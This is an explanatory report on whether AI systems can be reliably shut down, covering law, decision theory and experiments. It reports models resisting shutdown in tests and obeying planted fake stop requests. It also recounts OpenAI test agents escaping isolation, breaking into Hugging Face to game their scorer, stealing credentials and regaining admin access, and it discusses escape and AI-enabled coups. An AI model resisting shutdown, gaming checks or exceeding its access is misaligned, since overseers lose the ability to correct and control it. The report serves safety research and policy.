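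Perez also found that none of the forty covers the servers an agent runs on, the specialised chips or the power supply. If an order to a developer failed, officials would therefore have no emergency power over the company that owned the machines. None sets the sequence in which companies should act when each controls part of a system. In almost every case, the decision to stop depends on what the regulated company knows and chooses to report. The exceptions he found are Korea's test of imminent harm and Vietnam's temporary power over older systems, where officials can judge the danger for themselves.

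He found no rule on who may allow a system to restart or what evidence they would need. Without such a rule, a company under pressure from its customers might restart a dangerous model after a superficial repair, or an official might keep a safe one switched off because nobody could say what would justify restarting it. Uncertainty about restarting could also make people slower to stop a system.

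The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 suggest what a rule might require. The US government had pointed to a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter to block it, the government checked the filter, and the company restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The process took less than three weeks and seems to have been orderly, but no statute required any of it. Another company might have negotiated a quicker return with less evidence.

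Sobel's amendment would have dealt with two of these omissions by covering data centres and setting conditions for reopening them. It left much to later regulations, including who would judge whether an operator had met the conditions. The British government rejected the amendment, although it was more complete in those two respects than anything in Perez's survey.

### A condition of sale, but not a permit

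Laws passed by other governments make shutdown one duty among many. Korea's 2020 act lists it among several protective measures. In the EU's AI Act, the stop button is part of the rules on human oversight, and a provider must also produce technical documentation and instructions, among other things. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider will need a stop to sell a high-risk system lawfully, but it will still have to meet every other requirement.

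Shutdown requirements are weaker for frontier models. The EU can take a general-purpose model off its market, but does not specifically require the developer to build a shutdown mechanism. China regulates the services that companies offer with such models. Governments outside the United States therefore offer little support for the view that a shutdown mechanism makes a powerful model acceptable to build, and not much more for the view that every powerful model must have one.

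In October, a month after the British government turned down the kill switch, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, came close to rejecting outright the argument that developers may release a system as long as someone can withdraw it later. "If you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system," he told developers, according to ITPro. On that principle, developers have to show that they can control a system's risks before they release it.

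## Whether a misaligned system could be switched off

At best, a shutdown mechanism ends the harm that a misaligned system is doing, without correcting the system's goal. Critics doubt that it would reliably do even that, because a capable system may have reason to prevent people from shutting it down. They add that if a flaw in training gave the system its goal, shutting the system down does not fix that flaw, which may well affect the developer's next model.

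### Why most goals favour staying on

A robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, if it could plan ahead and recognise that the coffee will not arrive if it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation would help with almost any objective. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

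In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to this argument because a system may have many goals, and staying on may help with one while conflicting with another. If the system also cares about people's wishes, defying a shutdown order would conflict with that goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to mathematical versions of the argument, which is that we can infer little about what a particular system will do from what most possible goals would favour, because developers don't pick a model's goals at random.

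Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to connect the mathematics to training. They assumed that training rules out goals that lead to poor behaviour in the situations it covers, and that all remaining goals are equally likely. In a new situation, each goal that favours shutdown then has at least one counterpart that favours carrying on. If there are many ways to carry on, these counterparts greatly outnumber the goals that favour shutdown.

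Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. He is probably right that models generalise much better than this assumption implies. But nobody knows how well they would generalise to a situation very different from their training, such as a first real opportunity to escape human control.

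### The Off-Switch Game

If a fixed goal gives a machine reason to avoid shutdown, a machine that is unsure of its goal might be less likely to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tests this idea with a simple model. A robot wants whatever is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human either allow it or press the off switch.

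Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who never makes a mistake, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting the human control the switch.

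Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Then

Value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is worth more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the human errs half the time, deferring is worth 1, so the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

The 0.4 threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the robot thinks its action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, deferring is better than acting only while the human's error rate e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will defer only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a faultless human, and loses by deferring to one who might err. Refusing to defer can be the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell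 and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a machine that is confident and mistaken would be just as unwilling to defer to its operators.

The robot must also have the right amount of uncertainty about what people want. If its designers make it too unsure, it will keep proposing the wrong things or doing nothing useful. In the model, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself whether to proceed.

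In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Tobias Wängberg and colleagues extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. They found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The result therefore doesn't require the original paper's assumptions about probability, but it still assumes that the robot wants what is best for the human.

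A misaligned system fails that condition. If its goal differs from the person's, the person's decision to press the switch gives it no information about whether its plan serves that goal, so it treats the decision as a random interruption. In the example, if the action is worth 2 to the system and the person allows it half the time, deferring is worth only 1. The game thus shows how an off switch could work for a machine that already shares our aims and recognizes that it may have misunderstood them, but this result offers no protection against a machine with different aims.

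### What Thornley proved

Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, never tries to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 he proved three theorems that suggest it is hard to create an agent that meets all three requirements.

Thorstad describes an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. The agent has consistent preferences, plans by working back from what it expects to do later, and has no aversion to tampering with the button in itself. If it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what would happen after a press, it will try to cause one. It therefore leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

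In Perez's summary, the three theorems together show a tradeoff in which some of the qualities that make an agent useful also strengthen its incentive to interfere. These qualities include patience and the ability to discriminate finely between options. An agent that cares about results years away has more to lose from an early shutdown, so it will sacrifice more to avoid one.

Thorstad replies that nobody has asked the agent in the first theorem to stop. A dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but it may drop it when its owner tells it to. An AI system likewise learns from a shutdown request that people fear a bad outcome, and if it cares about their wishes, it will not be indifferent to tampering with the button after that request. Thornley argues that developers will struggle to build systems that always do what we want. Thorstad agrees that they may, but thinks that failing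 to always do what we want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

Thorstad's reply is a fair answer to anyone who treats the theorems as proof of catastrophe. It is less useful to supporters of the shutdown argument, who need a positive reason to believe that a dangerous system would stop. The reply gives such a reason only for systems that care what people want. A slightly misaligned system might well care enough to stop, but people most want a switch for badly misaligned systems, which might not care enough.

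### Designing a system that accepts shutdown

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described a "corrigible" agent as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It also does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. An agent that lets its programmers turn it off could still fail the last condition by building a successor without an off switch.

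Soares and his co-authors tried adjusting an agent's goal so that it valued shutting down as much as carrying on. If finishing a task is worth 10, the agent also gets 10 for shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors report that this makes the agent indifferent at best. It no longer has a reason to resist shutdown, but it has no reason to repair a broken switch either, and a small advantage to either option could decide which one it chooses.

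A heavy penalty for disobedience seems simpler, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey a shutdown order. If the agent loses a million points for defying the order, it still gains by doing so to complete a task worth two million. As Perez explains, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues, proves that no ordinary scale of value can make defiance always impermissible, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. Designers would instead have to rank obeying the stop above every other objective, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. The system's surroundings would also have to cope with an abrupt stop, since the system would obey even if stopping did more harm than carrying on.

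Thornley's own proposal builds on his first theorem. An agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter life has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button, so he suggests training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and showed almost no tendency to favour long games over short ones.

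Thorstad objects that a longer life is often worth having, because the agent can use it to do more good. If a short game offers one coin and a long game a hundred, an agent that picks each length half the time averages about 50 coins, while an ordinary agent gets the hundred. He calls the difference a safety tax. People might gladly accept it for a system that could otherwise do terrible harm, but a company competing for customers might not. The result also comes from agents on a grid, which are much simpler than frontier models, so it may not carry over to them.

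### How often models resist

Experiments on real models have produced very different rates of resistance to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Perez reports that some 2025 models resisted in up to 97 per cent of runs. Thorstad gives a range of 88 to 95 per cent for the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4).

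The researchers had told the models to finish the problems, so some of this may have been confusion about which instruction took priority. When explicitly asked to allow shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to 0 and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4's was still 72 per cent. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the behaviour in three models by giving clearer instructions. But Perez notes that most models resisted shutdown more when the researchers put the request in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's.

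Misbehaviour rates are lower in ordinary situations. Chen Chen and colleagues tested 21 AI agents in realistic, harmless-looking scenarios for *The Shadow Self* (2026). Perez reports that the rate was about 16 per cent when the motive was avoiding shutdown and 26 per cent when it was avoiding effort.

Newer models have done better still. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-style tasks that offered a shortcut, usually a forbidden one. Resisting shutdown was only one of several kinds of shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one. Telling a model that its task was critical made no difference, but blocking every permitted way to finish raised the rate from about 2 to 18 per cent.

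The most direct test of 2026 models is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). It inserted stop requests into recordings of programming work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. In 63,000 trials, the overall rate of non-compliance ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 per cent across three sets of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent on any set.

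The researchers also ran smaller tests without the signature check. In some, they hid a fake stop request in a file or database result that the model had to read. The correct response was to ignore the request. The table gives results for the set of tasks with the highest overall rate.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Obeyed a planted fake, no check |
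|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, models tended either to ignore genuine stop requests or to obey fake ones. Fable 5 carried on after nearly a quarter of genuine requests but was hard to fool, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped no matter who asked. Some refusals are reasonable caution, because a model that obeys every stop request is easy to sabotage. The check removed most refusals of genuine requests, but some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still did not stop, often because they had work to finish.

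### What the tests cannot show

The experiments used different tasks and counted different things, so these figures do not show a fall from 97 per cent to nearly zero. Small samples can also miss rare failures. GPT-5.5 took no shortcut in 168 runs, but a model that took a shortcut once every 200 runs on average would have about a 43 per cent chance of the same result.

A larger problem is that the tests mostly measure whether a model drops a task that somebody has just given it. The worry about misalignment concerns unintended goals that a model acquired in training, and a model might resist shutdown much more strongly to protect those goals than to finish a program. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their method also cannot detect a system that prevents the shutdown request from being made. A model that persuaded its operator not to shut it down would therefore get a perfect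 score.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Biyani's team asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Transcripts based on standard benchmarks averaged about 0.95 or higher, while those based on real developers' sessions averaged 0.79, close to the score for genuine use. Realistic tests are therefore possible, but a very capable system might still spot them. Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, warns that such a system might resist only when it expected to succeed. Developers would then see fewer incidents as the danger grew.

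### Controls that do not need the model's cooperation

A system's refusal to stop may not matter if operators can stop it without its cooperation. A model can act only through the software around it, and Perez concludes that stopping an agent should depend on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. In a small example from Biyani's experiment, a model answered a stop request by proposing another command, but the researchers' software did not carry it out, so the refusal had no effect.

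The best reply to the first half of the objection is that cutting the power stops a machine whatever its goals are, so an operator who can do that does not need to solve Thornley's puzzle. For today's models, this reply is strong wherever the operator has kept permissions narrow and the controls out of the model's reach.

Containment becomes weaker as systems become more capable, because it relies on the system being unable to get past the controls, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did, rather than on its willingness to comply. People are part of the controls too, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) points out that a system restricted to sending text could still persuade someone to change its environment. Blocking all output would be safer, but it would make the system useless.

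### The safety valve and the next model

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes making a system's own abilities trigger its shutdown. Developers would give the system the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of doing useful work. They would run it inside two barriers, with a shutdown button between them. The inner barrier would be just weak enough that a system approaching any dangerous ability could get through it and press the button. A weaker system could not reach the button and would do the useful work instead.

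Conitzer lists the conditions for this to work. Designers must foresee every dangerous ability and make sure a weaker version of each is enough to reach the button. Capabilities must grow gradually enough that developers test such a system before they build a dangerous one. The system must then press the button at once, without first launching other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Finally, it must be true that developers "will in fact immediately stop creating stronger AI at that point".

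The last assumption is about how people would behave, which engineers cannot guarantee. Conitzer worries that developers would strengthen the inner barrier and restart the system, perhaps repeatedly, until it had an unforeseen dangerous ability. He notes that the same concern applies to any approach that relies on shutting down a system when something looks wrong.

The chance of an unstopped failure also grows with the number of models. Suppose each new model has a 5 per cent chance of failing dangerously, and the shutdown mechanism works nine times in ten. The chance of an unstopped failure is then 0.5 per cent for one model and about 4.9 per cent over ten, if their failures are independent. They will not be independent if the models inherit the same fault from the same training methods. The risk could then be much lower than 4.9 per cent if the developer finds the cause after the first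 shutdown, and much higher if it doesn't.

The cause of a model's bad behaviour may be hard to find. A developer can retrain the model until the behaviour disappears from tests. However, Conitzer warns that training can produce a system that seems to pursue the right objective but does so only where people can check. The retrained model might then pass every test the original failed, and the developer would have no obvious reason to switch it off.

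## Whether a shutdown would come in time, reach every copy and be affordable

An AI system that never resists shutdown can still do a lot of damage if people are slow to stop it. They have to detect the danger, work out which system is causing it, decide to stop it and carry out the decision. Then they have to recover, which includes deciding whether the system can run again. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had trouble with each of these steps, even though the agents had no customers and ran on machines it controlled.

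### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

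The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace a security alert to the test and let it continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start looking for material on Hugging Face |
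| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face and begins containing it |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff fixed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, among other measures. But the attack was already weakening. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of 12 July many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators the researchers had identified, and that the break-in had produced little of use for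 tricking the scorer. The attack might have lasted longer if OpenAI had given the agents more time.

Locking the agents out of Hugging Face did not shut them down. From 13 to 19 July, agents at OpenAI went back to attacking the company's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### From the first sign to the restart

In late May, well before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. Detection therefore has to include telling someone who can act, which OpenAI's staff did not do effectively.

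OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack by comparing evidence, which took longer than detecting it. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions without finding out which model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that the attackers had reached its data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen Hugging Face credentials that its own investigators had found. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI realised it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found one of OpenAI's server names.

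The decision on 27 June is perhaps the most worrying part of the story for supporters of a shutdown switch. OpenAI's staff knew which test was causing the alert, and that agents were using an internal service to communicate and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Stopping it would have delayed some research, and no customer would have noticed. Staff could have stopped the test eleven days before the attack began, and probably did not because they did not realise how serious the activity was.

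Carrying out the shutdown also took time. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. Within three hours, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and removed 22 such accounts early on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down everything running on the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July, they found another version still running and shut it down.

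OpenAI had also restarted too early. On 5 and 6 July, it fixed the weakness it had found, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI had competently repaired the problems it knew about, but the people who approved the restart did not understand what the agents had been doing.

Most of this evidence about the response comes from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the response. OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent failures of this kind. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also judged from the report that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

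OpenAI has since changed its rules. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Under a rule like this, staff would have had to explain on 27 June why it was safe to continue. OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds, which would bring the procedure closer to a failsafe in the engineering sense.

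An hour may still be too long. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and stolen credentials were on the message board by 05:04. A monitor that detected only the break-in would have been too late to prevent the theft, though it would have left eleven hours to act before an agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this attack, so this is weaker evidence of how well it would detect the next one.

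### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez examined many more cases, using 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each report by rules he had written beforehand. He settled their disagreements by a procedure also fixed in advance. He excluded 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

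Nobody stopped the system in 972 of those cases, or about 80 per cent. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off built into the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, officials ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34.

Some of the 972 cases ended before anyone could have intervened. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had failed to distinguish from the sky, killing the Tesla's driver. Withdrawing the software afterwards would not have counted as a stop under Perez's rules, because the harm was already done.

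Perez also found that in 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or the technology did not exist.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical capacity missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
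| All | 506 | 126 |

A law requiring companies to build shutdown mechanisms would help most with physical harms, where the technology was usually missing. Giving officials the power to order a shutdown would help more with the other kinds of harm. Neither measure would necessarily have helped in the 340 cases where people had a way to stop the system but didn't use it.

Across the whole sample, a stop was available in 580 incidents, and people used it in 238 of them, or 41 per cent. That figure is not really comparable with the earlier worked example, in which a stop had to succeed about 82 per cent of the time to break even, because the database mostly records things that went wrong. If an engineer switches off a faulty system before it hurts anyone, there may be nothing to report. The true rate of use is therefore probably higher than 41 per cent, but nobody knows by how much.

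The sample also favours visible harms such as deepfakes, because it depends on what journalists and others choose to report. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or later. Perez found only two in which a system resisted being stopped. About 10 per cent involve systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. People stopped these systems in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for simple tools. But when a stop was missing, the gap was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, which is too few to support firm conclusions about systems like OpenAI's.

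The classifications are also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classifications of five.

The split between legal and technical gaps is the least secure result. Perez's rules counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he accepts that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. If every informational gap counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80 to 43 per cent. Reclassifying them all would go too far, but the split depends heavily on this one rule. The finding that most systems kept running is more secure, because resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share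 that kept running to about 86 per cent.

### Copies the developer cannot reach

OpenAI needed until 29 July to find every running version of a model family on its own machines, and finding copies on other people's machines would be much harder. In an appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that the first task in an emergency shutdown is to find the hardware, perhaps by tracing the internet address the system is using. They consider shutdown relatively straightforward if the system runs only in a few known data centres.

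That still requires authorities to know in advance where the specialised chips are, which they could learn by tracking shipments and inspecting data centres. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking, inspections or controls at the data centre itself, such as switches that disable chips. Chips that securely report their own location would be faster to find, but these are much less developed.

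Barnett and colleagues doubt that a shutdown is technically possible if copies of the AI system have spread to personal computers. They suggest research into cutting off parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, and spreading cyber weapons. Each would be a disaster for many people with no connection to the AI system.

Even a very good search is likely to miss at least one copy when there are many. If investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they will find all the copies about 90 per cent of the time when there are 10, but only about 37 per cent when there are 100.

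The best reply is that the most capable models need expensive chips, so few places can run them. This makes a shutdown more feasible for the largest models today, but the reply will weaken as engineers find ways to run capable models on cheaper hardware. It is already weak for models with published weights. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon match the capabilities behind the July attack. If an open model carried out a similar attack, investigators might identify the model but find no developer able to shut it down.

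Governments could restrict the release of dangerous open models, and Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to that. But open models can be useful in an emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack code. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. No company can withhold a model run this way, which helped the defenders but also makes open models dangerous when attackers use them.

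Shutting down a model also does not remove what it has already put in place. Some agents in the July attack set up programs to send information to the other agents after their own runs ended. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found signing keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the first model would not have removed those keys.

### What a stop costs

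A company can shut down an internal test without inconveniencing customers. Shutting down a model that hospitals, banks and other businesses use every day could be far more expensive, and the expense affects when a stop makes sense. If stopping costs C and would prevent harm H if the danger is real, then a stop is worthwhile when

p × H > C,

where p is the chance that the danger is real. Suppose H is 100. If stopping costs 1, a 1 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify it. If customers have come to depend on the model and stopping costs 30, the operator should wait until the chance reaches 30 per cent. Evidence usually takes time to gather, so a higher threshold means a later stop, even if the operator cares about everyone affected.

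A company may have an even higher threshold for shutting a system down, because it bears the cost of stopping but not all of the harm. If stopping costs 1 and the total harm would be 100, the expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping once the danger is more than 1 per cent likely. A company that would bear only a tenth of that harm has a financial reason to wait until the danger is 10 per cent likely.

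Aviation regulators have faced a similar choice. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and the agency grounded the fleet three days later. Perez calls the grounding the most consequential use of official stopping power in his sample. The case shows that regulators can order a very expensive stop, but that they may wait for a lot of evidence first.

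Waiting is sometimes right, because a needless shutdown can hurt people too. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed procedures and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days in many places because staff had to repair machines by hand. The crash was accidental, but a mistaken order to stop a widely used AI model could have similar effects. The model might restart quickly if its weights were intact, but restoring the work it had left unfinished could take much longer.

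Dependence also grows after deployment. In its first year of using AI to read scans, a hospital may still have enough radiologists to manage without it. If by the fifth year it has stopped replacing radiologists who leave, shutting down the AI will disrupt care far more. So the argument that a system is acceptable because people can stop it may be sound at release but weaken as more customers come to rely on the system.

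### Making it cheaper to stop

Operators can lower the cost by stopping only part of what is running. OpenAI, for example, is building tools to halt tests by task, agent or type of test. A partial stop requires less evidence, so staff can act sooner, but a partial stop works only if they correctly identify the source of the danger. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July were a partial stop, and they failed because the agents found another way out.

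A short pause is another option. Barnett and colleagues recommend circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that an AI failure in one part does not spread through the rest. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if prices fall 7 per cent in a day, and did so four times in March 2020. The exchanges don't have to prove that the market is malfunctioning, and traders know when trading will resume. Pausing an AI service could work similarly, if its customers had prepared for it.

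Preparation mostly means having a backup. Hospitals keep generators, and many practise working from paper records in case their computers fail. Hugging Face advises other organisations to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run on their own machines. A backup needs to be different enough from the main system to survive the same problem. An older version of the same model may share the flaw, and a rival's model may run in the same data centre.

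Drills would show whether these plans work, how long a stop takes and which services fail unexpectedly. Each drill would interrupt some real work, but regular drills might discourage customers from becoming too dependent on AI. A hospital that had to manage without its AI system for one afternoon a month would have a strong reason to keep enough staff.

### Harms without an emergency

All of these measures depend on something eventually looking like an emergency, but some harms build up without ever doing so. Courts relied on COMPAS scores for years, for example, without any single day being much worse than the one before. From the mid-2010s, Australia's "robodebt" system automatically issued welfare debts using averaged income figures that often did not match what people had actually earned. The government stopped using the method in November 2019, shortly before a court set aside one of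 the debts, and later agreed to refund about 470,000 of them.

Chatbots can also harm people one at a time. Of the 51 physical-harm cases in Perez's sample where the technology needed for a stop was missing, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, and most of those concerned self-harm or bad medical advice. A developer with millions of users might see nothing unusual in its overall figures, and a rule triggered only by ten deaths in one incident might never apply.

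Regular reviews suit such harms better than an alarm does. A government could let permission to use a system expire every two years unless its operator showed, with evidence from the people affected, that it was working acceptably. Use would then stop by default, and nobody would have to identify when a gradual harm became an emergency. The reviews could still become a formality, especially for a system that had become hard to replace.

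## Who controls the switch, and the concentration of power

A rule that lets someone stop an AI system within minutes gives that person considerable power. Critics of the shutdown argument object that a switch does nothing about the power a working, obedient system gives its owner, and also that people can abuse the switch. Answering both objections together is hard, because letting an outsider stop the owner's system adds another person who might abuse a switch.

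### What an obedient system gives its owner

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. At present, anyone who attempts a coup needs help from many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader might no longer need their cooperation.

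Davidson and his co-authors describe three main dangers. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person rather than to the law. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems might pass it on to later systems they help develop. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

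In all three cases, the system does what somebody wants. If that person also holds the switch, they have no reason to use it. Solving the technical problem of shutdown could even make matters worse, because a leader planning a coup would rather use machines that always stop on command than machines that might turn against their owner.

A shutdown switch could help prevent a coup if someone other than the plotters held it. A legislature, for example, might be able to halt the army's AI systems. But it would have to discover the plot in time, and a leader who expected this would try to take over the switch first. The power to shut down AI systems could also help someone carry out a coup. An official who could order every company's models offline except an ally's could give that ally exclusive access to working models.

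Davidson and his co-authors favour other safeguards, including audits for secret loyalties, wider access to powerful capabilities, and rules that AI systems must not assist a coup. A system can refuse to assist a coup and still let people turn it off. The leader might then turn it off and train a more obliging replacement, so other people need some control over training too.

This danger depends on AI replacing most of the people whose refusal now matters, which it has not done. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, makes the bold guess that AIs will make up 99 per cent of the workforce, including soldiers and police, within 20 years. Owners can misuse obedient systems long before then. Platformer notes that three large unions sued the US departments of State and Homeland Security in October 2025, alleging that the departments had used AI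 to monitor people's political views on a mass scale. If the unions are right, a switch controlled by those departments would not have protected anyone from the monitoring.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

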